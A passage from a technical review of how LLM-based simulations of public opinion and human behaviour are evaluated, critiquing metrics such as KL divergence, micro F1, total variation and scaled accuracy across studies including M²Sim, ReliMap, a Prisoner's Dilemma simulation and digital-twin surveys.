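| Reversals | Profile only | 5.488 | 0.454 | 0.438 | 0.353 | 0.484 | 4.65 |
| Reversals | MF-LLM | 1.643 | 0.276 | 0.243 | 0.416 | 0.572 | 3.88 |
| Reversals | M²Sim | 0.543 | 0.213 | 0.199 | 0.453 | 0.607 | 3.84 |

Over 300 steps, M²Sim and MF-LLM are nearly tied. Over full events, M²Sim's KL divergence is a quarter of MF-LLM's, so its overall distribution of labels stays much closer to the real one. Its micro F1 is only 0.024 higher, so it is only slightly better at giving individual comments the right label.

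The researchers call reversals the hardest setting. That is true of M²Sim on all six scores, but MF-LLM's Wasserstein distance, time-warping score and NLL are better on reversals than on the other full-length events. The two sets of events also differ in platform, topic and length, so the reversals may not explain the differences in scores.

The source of the news that turns opinion also matters. The paper says that simulated official accounts and media reporters generate these messages during the run, but it also calls them "externally grounded". If the simulator had to invent the officials' finding about the competition, reproducing the reversal would be an impressive forecast. If it received the real announcement at the right moment, the reversal tests whether its users react as real people did.

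Simulated users may change their opinions without influencing one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that simulated citizens often changed their positions during a debate, but did so to a similar extent when they couldn't see what the others had written. The same control would suit opinion reversals. Researchers could show simulated users the news but hide other users' posts, then check whether opinion still reverses.

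### How small errors grow

Suppose a real crowd stays evenly split between supporters and opponents, while a simulator adds 0.01 percentage points to the supporters' share at every step:

| Step | Simulated supporters | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 53% | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.020 |
| 3,000 | 80% | 0.223 |
| 4,500 | 95% | 0.830 |

Between steps 300 and 4,500, the error in the share grows by a factor of 15 and the KL divergence by a factor of more than 400. At step 300, the divergence would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise, so this simulator would look as good as a perfect one.

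Whether an error keeps growing depends on how the simulated users react to it. If e is the current error in the share and b is the new error added at each step, then

next e = λe + b

The table assumes λ = 1, so every past error persists. With λ = 0.99, users correct 1 per cent of the error at each step, and the error levels off at one percentage point. If users conform to the crowd, λ is above 1 and the error grows exponentially. In a short test, these cases can look almost the same.

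In M²Sim's ablation study, the researchers removed one component at a time. Without the Transformer's special training, KL divergence over 300 steps fell from 0.0453 to 0.0449, and the time-warping score improved by 19 per cent. Over full events, however, KL divergence rose from 0.309 to 0.877 without this training. The short test alone would have given researchers good reason to leave out the component that mattered most over full events.

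Compounding errors may not explain all of the decline over full events, because the later parts may be harder to predict. Restarting the simulator from the real crowd's state at, say, step 5,000 and running it for 300 steps would help test this. If it did well, the errors in the full run would mostly come from compounding. Mi and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale, starting forecasts of a rumour at steps 20, 34, 43 and 70. The forecasts that started later were more accurate, but they also had less of the event left to predict.

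A simulated population can also be wrong without much drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people values from the World Values Survey and let them talk. With GPT-4o, only 1.9 per cent shifted noticeably between their first two conversations and their whole history, even by the strict criterion. Yet the simulated population didn't reproduce the large group of real respondents with moderate values, and correcting drift wouldn't fix that.

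### Two sets of scores for MF-LLM

Both papers test MF-LLM on Weibo events over about 300 steps with the same small Qwen2 model, and their scores have the same names. The values are very different:

| Score | Profile only, MF-LLM paper | Profile only, M²Sim paper | MF-LLM, its own paper | MF-LLM, M²Sim paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.966 | 0.110 | 0.512 | 0.049 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.062 | 0.106 |
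| Macro F1 | 0.463 | 0.581 | 0.495 | 0.586 |
| Micro F1 | 0.823 | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.698 |
| NLL | 4.14 | 4.07 | 2.81 | 3.93 |

MF-LLM's KL divergence is ten times lower in the newer paper, but its Wasserstein distance is 70 per cent higher and its micro F1 is worse. Easier events alone are unlikely to produce that combination. The profile-only simulator's KL divergence also falls almost ninefold, which suggests that the measurement changed rather than MF-LLM.

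The number of comments per window is one likely cause. Mi and colleagues used 16, but the M²Sim paper doesn't give a number. With 16 comments per window, sampling noise alone would produce a KL divergence of about 0.06 on a dimension with two classes, and more on the others, so an average of 0.049 would be surprisingly low. Larger windows have less noise and fewer empty classes. Replacing zeros with a larger constant would also lower the score, but neither paper states the constant it used.

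The events differ too. Mi and colleagues describe events with 100 to 1,000 users, whereas the M²Sim researchers chose events with more than 1,000 steps.

Micro F1 may not even measure the same thing in both papers. The MF-LLM paper leaves open whether its program compares labels user by user or only compares the totals. For M²Sim, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality settles the question:

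KL ≥ 2 × TV²

M²Sim's KL divergence over 300 steps is 0.045. Assuming natural logarithms and averages over the same windows, total variation averages at most 0.15, so the simulated and real totals overlap by at least 85 per cent. Micro F1 is only 0.71, so it can't be a measure of that overlap. The program presumably pairs each simulated comment with a real one.

The version of MF-LLM tested in the M²Sim paper appears to have gained far less from training than the original, although the paper lists training settings for both of MF-LLM's models. Its NLL of 3.93 is much closer to the 4.09 that Mi and colleagues report without fine-tuning than to their 2.81 with it. The real comments seem to be about equally predictable in both papers, because the profile-only simulator predicts them about equally well. M²Sim's large lead over full events may therefore come partly from comparison with a weak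 copy of MF-LLM.

Sharing a dataset doesn't prevent these problems. *IntervenSim* uses an existing benchmark of social media events to make its results comparable with earlier simulations, but the M²Sim paper also reused an existing corpus and still had them. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers can attribute simulated opinion changes to a language model only if they test every model under the same protocol. The M²Sim paper tests all its simulators under one protocol, so its ranking of them is more informative than any comparison with figures from other studies.

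Scores would be comparable across papers only if each paper published its test events, the window size, how it handles empty classes, the distances between classes, the rule for pairing comments and the exact annotator. Each paper would also have to release the fine-tuned models it used as baselines. The M²Sim paper links to its code, which may provide some of this. Publishing the labels for every real and simulated comment would help most, because others could then recompute all the scores except the likelihood in their own way. The M²Sim researchers could also have run MF-LLM on its original events first, to check that the method still scored about 0.5.

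### Better F1, worse totals

On opinion reversals, removing the Transformer's special training raised micro F1 from 0.607 to 0.623 and macro F1 from 0.453 to 0.465, but it also more than doubled KL divergence, from 0.543 to 1.175. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off in which this version fits the labels at each step but produces a less coherent development over many steps.

The likelihood does not support that reading, because removing the training worsened NLL from 3.84 to 4.06, meaning the model was worse at predicting what real users wrote at each step. On the ordinary full-length events, removing the training also lowered micro F1 from 0.639 to 0.619. The paper lists a single random seed and does not give the number of test events or any measure of spread, so the gain of 0.017 may be chance.

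If the gain is real, it could reflect a trade-off between labeling individual users correctly and matching the totals. Suppose 50 of 100 real users oppose a proposal, 45 are neutral and 5 support it. Simulator X produces these totals but labels 57 users correctly (30 opponents, 26 neutral users and 1 supporter). Simulator Y produces 52 opponents, 48 neutral users and no supporters, but labels 69 users correctly (36 opponents and 33 neutral users).

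| Score | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (one in a million for an empty class) | 0 | 0.49 |
| Micro F1 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Macro F1 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Y gives more information about individual users, while X is better for estimating the number of supporters. Per-class results for the two versions of M²Sim would show whether small classes disappeared in the same way.

### When the training target is also the score

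M²Sim learns to reduce the KL divergence between the real and predicted shares of positive, neutral and negative users. KL divergence is also one of the evaluation scores, and one of the eight scored dimensions has the same three classes. M²Sim's lead is widest on that dimension, which the paper calls "state" and MF-LLM called "attitude". M²Sim also does well on sentiment and stance, which are closely related to state.

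Training a model to improve a particular metric is legitimate, and the Weibo test events are separate from the training events, but the gain on that metric will tend to overstate the gains on others. On opinion reversals, M²Sim's KL divergence is 67 per cent lower than MF-LLM's, its Wasserstein distance is 23 per cent lower and its time-warping score is 18 per cent lower. Its micro F1 is 6 per cent higher, and its NLL is only 1 per cent lower.

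A simple baseline would show how much the simulated users contribute. The Transformer already predicts the three shares, so a program could draw each user's state from them without generating any text. If this baseline scored as well as M²Sim on the state dimension, M²Sim's score there would be evidence that the Transformer forecasts well, not that the simulated users are realistic.

A measure that wasn't used in training could test the rest. One of the reversal events concerns a plan to raise the retirement age, which met strong resistance until officials stressed that the change would be flexible and voluntary. Researchers could count how many real and simulated users mention flexibility as the mood improves. A simulator whose users calm down without mentioning it would reproduce the change in mood for the wrong reason. *POSIM* (2026), another simulator of public opinion on Weibo, uses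 the term "superficial agreement" for simulations whose outputs match the data while their inner workings remain opaque.

### Checking the annotator

The M²Sim paper says that the work on MF-LLM "empirically validated" this way of labelling comments. But the July 2025 MF-LLM preprint gives neither the results of its comparison of annotator models nor a rate of agreement with human labels.

The M²Sim researchers did run a check of their own. Five people labelled 100 comments each on all eight dimensions without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. The sample contained 200 real and 300 simulated comments. The people and the model agreed on 89.2 per cent of the 4,000 labels, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.735:

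kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the researchers pooled all the labels, chance would have produced about 59 per cent agreement. The weakest dimension was "sentiment state", with a macro F1 of 0.578. MF-LLM's labelling instructions use that name for the six emotions, but it could also mean the positive, neutral and negative states that M²Sim was trained on. If it means the latter, the weak result is more serious, because the same labels were probably used for both training and scoring.

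Only one person labelled each comment, so the check doesn't show how often people agree with one another. The paper also combines real and simulated comments in its agreement rates, which hides any difference in how well the annotator labels the two. The researchers already have the labels needed to report the rates separately.

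## ReliMap and a cooperation game: population fit without individual accuracy

M²Sim came much closer to the real totals than MF-LLM did, but labelled individual comments only slightly better. When each simulated user stands for one real user, the limit that follows from Gibbs and Su's definition of total variation restricts how far these two kinds of score can diverge:

total variation distance ≤ 1 − accuracy

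To prove it, let P(c) and Q(c) be the real and simulated shares of class c. The users whom the simulator rightly puts in c belong to both groups, so their share of the population is at most the smaller of P(c) and Q(c). Adding up over the classes gives

accuracy ≤ Σ min(P(c), Q(c))

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them, and each set of shares adds up to 1, so the right-hand side equals 1 − ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|, or 1 minus total variation. The inequality holds for any two paired random quantities, and Levin uses it in *Coupling* to study how quickly random processes settle down.

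The quantity 1 − accuracy is the share of users the simulator gets wrong. Total variation is what remains of that share after errors in opposite directions cancel. A simulator with 95 per cent accuracy has a total variation of at most 0.05, so high accuracy guarantees a good population fit. At 40 per cent accuracy the limit is 0.6, which guarantees very little. A perfect fit is possible even at zero accuracy, as in the 100-user example.

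### Revealing a profile step by step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured both individual accuracy and population fit with a framework called ReliMap. They had eleven language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two DeepSeek models and seven Qwen3 models) answer as particular people. They gave the models more and more of each person's profile and measured how accuracy and total variation changed.

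| Dataset | People | Items in a full profile | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 1,000 | 100 | the German party the person feels closest to |
| Immigration | 9,994 | 200 | how the person rates immigrants' effect on the country's development |
| Religion | 500 | 80 | whether churches have too much or too little power |
| Media | 150 | 30 earlier posts | the user's attitude to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price |

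The first three come from established surveys. Their profiles contain personal details and answers to other questions, such as how worried the person is about climate change. The fourth comes from Chinese social media, and GPT-4o supplied the correct answers by sorting users' real posts about the event into five attitudes. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of these labels and found no mistakes, but with so few checked, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

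Accuracy generally rose as the profiles filled up, but the gains shrank, partly because most survey items provide little information about the answer being predicted. When the researchers measured how much each item alone reduces uncertainty about a person's answer, the most informative fifth of the items accounted for about half of the total.

The next table shows two of the Qwen3 models on the Party question, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 235 billion.

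| Share of profile shown | Accuracy, 8B | Total variation, 8B | Accuracy, 235B | Total variation, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 0.69 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 26.7% | 0.34 | 30.6% | 0.29 |
| 40% | 30.8% | 0.34 | 36.3% | 0.22 |
| 60% | 32.0% | 0.29 | 38.3% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 31.7% | 0.38 | 38.9% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 28.8% | 0.31 | 41.3% | 0.15 |

Without a profile, the small model gets twice as many people right as the large one, but its totals are two and a half times as far off. Its total variation is 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.73 possible at its accuracy. Nearly all its errors therefore shift the totals in the same direction, presumably towards one popular party. The large model gets only one person in eight right, hardly better than picking among the nine parties at random, but most of its errors cancel.

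The first fifth of the profile halves the small model's total variation but barely changes its accuracy. It more than doubles the large model's accuracy but makes its totals slightly worse. Even with the full profile, the large model gets 59 per cent of people wrong. Its total variation is only 0.15 because about three quarters of those errors cancel out in the totals.

Wang and colleagues tabulate 69 such steps for three of the models across the four datasets. Accuracy and population fit moved in opposite directions in 26 per cent of them. By a count of their table, accuracy rose and fit worsened in 12 steps, and the reverse happened in 6.

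The 26 per cent figure is evidence that individual accuracy and population fit can diverge, but it is a less reliable estimate of how often they do. In 11 of the 18 steps, accuracy changed by less than 5 per cent of its previous value, and the table gives no margin of error. On the Media dataset, a relative change of 2.5 per cent amounts to at most four users. The count also depends on which distance measure is used. For GPT-4.1 on the Party question, adding the last fifth of the profile lowered total variation from 0.20 to 0.16 but raised KL divergence from 0.55 to 0.63.

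### More accurate answers about immigration, worse totals

One of the larger steps concerns the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Immigration question. When the researchers showed it 50 items of each profile instead of 25, its accuracy rose by 8.8 per cent in relative terms. Its answers changed as follows:

| Answer | Real people | Simulated, 25 items | Simulated, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
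| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

With 25 items, the differences from the real shares add up to 39.3 percentage points, and half of that gives a total variation of 0.197. With 50 items they add up to 43.5 points, for a total variation of 0.218. The extra items reduced the model's excess of "quite bad" answers but increased its excess of "quite good" answers.

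Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from better predictions about individuals. "Quite good" is the true answer for 31 per cent of people and "quite bad" for only 15 per cent, so changing an answer from "quite bad" to "quite good" roughly doubles its chance of being right, even for a person picked at random. If the model assigned all its answers at random in these proportions, its accuracy would rise from 24.5 to 26.4 per cent, a relative gain of 7.8 per cent. The researchers report only the relative change for this case, so it is unclear how much of the actual gain came from this effect.

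With answers scored from 1 to 5, the longer profile moved the simulated average from 3.06 to 3.17, closer to the real 3.23. But the standard deviation, which had matched the real 1.07, fell to 1.00. Someone who looked only at accuracy and the average would conclude that the longer profile had improved the match to both individuals and the population.

The reverse happened on the Media dataset when the same model read 25 earlier posts per user instead of 20. Its accuracy fell by 4.9 per cent, but its total variation also fell by about a fifth. With 20 posts, the model had sorted too many users into "bystander entertainer" and too few into "loyal advocate". The extra posts brought both totals closer to the real ones.

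Wang and colleagues also show mathematically that the error in the totals cannot exceed a sum of three errors: in which people the simulator includes, in their profiles and in their behaviour. They conclude that improving only one of these cannot make a simulation reliable. But the upper limit shows only that the totals will be right if all three parts are right. It doesn't show that all three have to be right. In the Party results, for example, the totals came out well because errors cancelled each other.

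### How a sample of real people would score

To find out how many simulated people a study needs, the researchers varied the number and measured the distance between their combined answers and those of the whole real group. As a human sampling baseline, they also drew random samples of real people and measured the distance from the whole group in the same way. A real person's answer is always that person's answer, so the only error left is the luck of the draw. With K possible answers and N people, this error is on average at most

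½ √((K − 1) / N)

Quadrupling the number of people halves this limit. In ReliMap, the error of the human samples falls towards zero as they grow, but the simulators' error does not. On the Party question with full profiles, GPT-4.1 had a total variation of 0.23 with 10 simulated people, 0.17 with 100 and 0.16 with 250. The small Qwen3 model went from 0.38 to 0.33 and then 0.31. Most of the improvement comes in the first 50 to 100 people. After that, adding simulated people only measures the simulator's bias more precisely.

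For nine parties, the formula gives an average error of at most 0.16 for a random sample of about 80 real respondents, so such a sample would do at least as well as GPT-4.1 did with 250 simulated ones. Simulating thousands more would not change this comparison.

The curves flatten between 50 and 100 because these simulators are so biased that sampling error soon matters little by comparison, so that range is not a general rule for sample size. A simulator with a bias of only 0.02 on a question with five answers might have to simulate about 2,500 people before its sampling error fell below its bias.

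### A cooperation game with human players

Players in a game react to one another, unlike survey respondents, so a simulated population can match the human totals even when its individual agents don't react as people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in a game for which they had extensive human data.

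The data come from an experiment with 1,229 people, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). Of these, 625 played on a virtual grid where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 played on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16. In each round, a player made one choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbour, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

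People played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours. On both networks, about 60 per cent cooperated at first, but the share soon dropped to 40 per cent and then fell slowly to about 30. In a control treatment of 59 rounds, the researchers gave everyone new neighbours each round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put a language model in each player's place, on the same networks and with the same payoffs. They called the two choices green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise a famous game. Of nine open-weight models, they chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its cooperation rate came closest to the human one. The overall rates therefore match partly because of how they chose the model, but they did not use the comparison of individual players to choose it.

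Like the humans, the simulated players cooperated less after the early rounds and then held steady, and the type of network made little difference while neighbours stayed fixed. The table compares how often individual players cooperated over the whole game.

| Condition | Human mean | Simulated mean | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
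| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The simulated players' average cooperation levels only roughly match people's. With fixed neighbours, they cooperated about a fifth less than people did. The variation between players matches much less well, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Some people almost always cooperated and others almost never did, while the simulated players on the grid all behaved much alike.

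A comparison with coin-tossing shows how much alike. If every player cooperated with the same probability p in each of T rounds, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

√(p (1 − p) / T)

For p = 0.291 and 51 rounds, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.064. The 625 simulated players on the grid had 0.069, so they differed from one another hardly more than they would by chance if they all had the same p. For the human players, the formula gives 0.068, but the actual figure was 0.170.

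The simulated players on the uneven network with fixed neighbours varied almost as much as people, but perhaps for a different reason. They all ran on the same model, so their differences may come from their positions in the network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no clear link between how many neighbours people had and how often they cooperated. Plotting the simulated players' cooperation against their number of neighbours would show whether they have such a link.

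Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison using Wasserstein distance. Their coin-tossers cooperated at the average human rate, and in three of the four conditions they came closer to the human distribution than the language model did. The coin-tossers had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the correct mean. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the language model's distance was 0.101, and the difference in means accounts for at least 0.077 of that. People in this condition varied two and a half times as much as chance would produce, so the researchers are wrong to infer from the coin-tossers' distance of 0.085 that chance largely explains human variety there.

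### Different reactions, same totals

People in the original experiment were what its researchers called moody conditional cooperators. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected responded little to their neighbours or, if anything, took advantage of the cooperative ones.

Like the human players, the simulated players reacted to their neighbours, but often more strongly. On the grid, simulated players who had just defected reacted in the opposite direction to humans who had done the same. The simulated probability of cooperating on the grid differed from the human probability by an average of 39 percentage points after a player had cooperated and 22 points after a player had defected.

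It may seem odd that totals can be roughly right when reactions are so wrong. Leave the neighbours aside and let a be the chance that a player who has just cooperated does so again, and b the chance that a player who has just defected switches to cooperating. The share of cooperators x is steady when x = ax + b(1 − x), which gives

x = b / (1 − a + b)

The share settles at 28.6 per cent both with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 and with a = 0.2 and b = 0.32, but players switch choices much more often in the second case. The study's simulated players also switched more often than people did, though the difference was smaller. On the grid with fixed neighbours, people repeated their previous choice 64 per cent of the time and simulated players 58 per cent.

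Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suspected that some human players had chosen at random, so they replaced some of the simulated players with ones that toss a fair coin. On the grid, turning 60 per cent of the players into coin-tossers halved the typical error in the cooperation rate over time, from 0.098 to 0.049. The typical error in reactions after cooperating kept falling up to 90 per cent coin-tossers, from 0.397 to 0.035. A coin toss doesn't depend on what the neighbours do, so these gains are not evidence that the language model makes decisions as people do. The researchers warn against treating the mixture as a correction that makes the model human-like.

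The study compares the variety of simulated and real players and their typical reactions. It doesn't strictly test individual accuracy, because it never compares each simulated player with the person who held the same position. A simulator could therefore pass both tests and still assign temperaments to the wrong people.

### When matching the totals is enough

There is a good case for testing only population fit when the goal is just to forecast totals. An election forecaster, for example, needs each party's share of the vote and doesn't need to know how each person voted. Choosing a simulator by individual accuracy can even make the totals worse. One of the two Qwen3 models without profiles had twice the other's individual accuracy but much worse totals. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept this use, provided that the totals are a limited outcome and conditions stay close to those of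 the human data.

The condition matters because, as with Simulator A, errors that cancel for one mix of people may not cancel for another. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), a study of how to estimate class totals, gives a similar warning about a classifier with 77 per cent accuracy and perfect totals. A short formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose a simulator recognises a share h of real supporters and wrongly turns a share f of everyone else into supporters. If the real share of supporters is p, the simulated share is

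hp + f(1 − p)

With h = 3/4, f = 1/6 and p = 0.4, the simulated share is also exactly 0.4, although the simulator is wrong about one person in five. If real support then rises to 0.7 and the error rates stay the same, simulated support rises only to 0.575. In general, the simulated change is h − f times the real one. A simulator with no information about individuals has h = f, so it would show no change at all. These errors would go unnoticed over a short period in which real support hardly moves.

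A forecast of an intervention's effect depends on how people react to it. In the example with two populations that both settle at 28.6 per cent cooperation, suppose a reward raises a, the chance of continuing to cooperate, by 0.2. Cooperation rises to 40 per cent in the first population but only to 35 per cent in the second. Population fit before the reward could not have distinguished the two, because their cooperation rates were the same.

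The cooperation study comes close to testing this. When people were given new neighbours each round, cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower on both networks. In the simulation, it was 5 points lower on the grid but 5 points higher on the uneven network, so the simulation got the direction of the change wrong there. The comparison is imperfect because the people went through both treatments in sequence and may have become more cynical with experience. But a planner who had checked only that the simulated levels were within 10 points of the human ones would have missed this error.

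In other experiments, models matched the direction of human effects somewhat better, but not their size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three language models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some of the people saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. The label shifted ratings among people and all three models. Its effect, measured by partial eta squared (roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the label accounts for), was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Gemma 2 and 0.168 for a small Llama model.

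This measure can be distorted if simulated people differ too little from one another, because the label then accounts for a larger share of the variation even when it moves the average rating by the right amount. Llama's figure means that its shift was about eight times the human one relative to the remaining spread, which could come from an exaggerated reaction, overly uniform ratings or both. Hoq and Weninger recommend using such simulations to screen hypotheses and human data to estimate the size of an effect. A platform choosing between two warning labels would usually base its decision on that size.

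## The question-average baseline: does the simulator know anything about the person?

A simulator can give many people the right answer simply because that answer is common. Part of the gain in accuracy from longer profiles on ReliMap's immigration question may have come about this way. To find out how much a simulator gets right about the particular person, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split every answer into two parts:

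answer = average human answer to the question + the person's deviation from that average

They distinguish three levels of fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to spread around that average as human answers do. Individual fidelity requires each person's predicted deviation from the average to match their actual deviation.

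Suppose four people rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree):

| | "Taxes are too low" | "Cities should limit cars" | "Hospitals need more staff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dan | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Question average | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A program that predicts 2, 4 and 6 for everybody has no information about any of them, yet it is never more than one point off. Studies of this kind usually score predictions by their distance from the real answer:

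scaled accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

The program scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Its correlation with each person's three answers is also high, between 0.87 and 1, because everyone agrees more with the statement about hospitals than with the one about taxes. Computing the correlation across the four people, one statement at a time, would expose the problem, because the program predicts the same answer for all four.

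### Shuffling the users

Another simulator might predict the real answers but swap Ana's with Carla's and Ben's with Dan's. Each question's average and spread would still be exactly right, but eight of the twelve predictions would be two points off. Its scaled accuracy would be 0.78, lower than that of the program that gives everyone the same answer.

Swapping predictions between people is also a test. It can't affect the averages or the spread, so any fall in the match between predicted and real deviations must come from information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues measure that match with what they call de-meaned R²:

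de-meaned R² = (correlation between real and predicted deviations)²

Both deviations are from the human average, and the correlation covers every person-question pair. The score runs from 0 to 1. Like any correlation, it doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that vary half as much as the real answers can still score 1.

In the main test, GPT-4.1 predicted 1,728 people's answers to 133 questions from their earlier survey answers. De-meaned R² was 4.44 per cent, but never exceeded 0.036 per cent when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions among people in the same study 10,000 times. The predictions therefore contain real information about individuals, but very little.

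In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about shuffling. They add that researchers can correct a simulator's averages with a small sample of human answers, but this correction cannot supply information about who differs from the average if the simulator's predictions contain none.

### What the question average scores on real data

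Ahn and colleagues compared language models with the question average on four public datasets. They calculated each average from the other participants' answers, so nobody's own answer helped to predict it. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its exact definition varies between datasets, so the two accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Question average's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
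|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 studies of the same pool of people) | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (a long US survey) | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (a 2016 US election survey) | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (40 social science studies) | fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The question average scores highest in every row, but it relies on human answers to the question under test. The models didn't have those answers, and nobody would have them for a new question, so the higher score doesn't make the average a better simulator. The average is useful because it shows how high a prediction can score without any information about the person.

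Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human respondents. By their criteria, 35 tested nothing beyond item-mean fidelity, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. Those six most needed the question average or an equivalent baseline, but none reported one. The criteria are strict, and the 35 include papers that matched one answer per person and then pooled the results, so not all of them looked only at averages. The search also wasn't designed to be representative of the field.

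### Digital twins: near the human score, with a correlation of 0.20

In one of those six papers, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, in three sessions. They then gave GPT-4.1-mini all of each person's answers except a held-out set, and asked it to predict those. A simulated person built from so much information about a real one is called a digital twin.

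People don't always repeat their own answers, so 100 per cent is an unreasonable target. Toubia and colleagues therefore asked the same people the held-out questions again in a fourth session and scored the new answers as if they were predictions of the old ones. This human retest scored 81.72 per cent and the twins scored 71.72 per cent. The paper gives the ratio as 87.67 per cent, which seems close to the human ceiling.

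The ratio is so high partly because it is measured from zero, a score that nobody would get in practice. Random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, since a random point on a short scale is often near the right one. The twins closed 56 per cent of the gap between random guessing and the retest. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the same evaluation, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of the retest score and the question average reached 92.6 per cent.

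Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same pool of people to take part in 19 new studies, the Megastudy in the table above. It had 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person:

| Information about the person | Scaled accuracy | Average correlation across people |
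|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation is above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version. So part of the 0.197 may reflect the version people saw rather than their personal characteristics.

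Peng and colleagues give a small example of how the two scores can diverge. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only the demographics predicts 3 for both. A model with full information predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

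The 87.67 per cent and the 0.197 can therefore both be right. Scaled accuracy is high for any prediction near the question average, whereas predicting that average does nothing to raise a correlation across people. Peng and colleagues also used new questions, but these explain less of the contrast than the choice of score does, since the twins' de-meaned R² was nearly as low on the original held-out questions (5.3 per cent) as on the new ones (4.4 per cent). An earlier study of simulated interviewees reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person, and predicting the question average also scores well on that measure.

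Papers still report scaled accuracy as a main result. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) calls it the field's settled measure of individual fidelity and reports a state-of-the-art score of 0.775 for a simulator of small merchants. That score is hard to interpret without the question average for the same survey. Every method scores high on surveys where people mostly agree, and in the Megastudy the question average alone scores 0.769.

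### Longer personas, other models and fine-tuning

One remedy is to give the model more information about each person. Ahn and colleagues tested this by rescoring the Megastudy predictions that GPT-4.1 had made at temperature 0. De-meaned R² was 0.10 per cent with no persona, 2.19 per cent with 14 demographic facts, 2.50 per cent with a summary of psychological traits, and 4.44 per cent with the full record, which added several hundred answers per person. The full record thus doubled the score achieved with demographics, but left over 95 per cent of the variation unexplained.

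GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini did no better than GPT-4.1, scoring between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent. But they ran at their default temperatures, and GPT-4.1 scored only 3.05 per cent at its own default, so its lead comes partly from running at a lower temperature, which makes answers less random. The newest of these models, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

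The records contain more usable information than GPT-4.1 extracted. Ahn and colleagues used the same records to predict deviations with a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, which reached 9.00 per cent. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers how each trait relates to each question, while a language model has to estimate those relationships from general knowledge.

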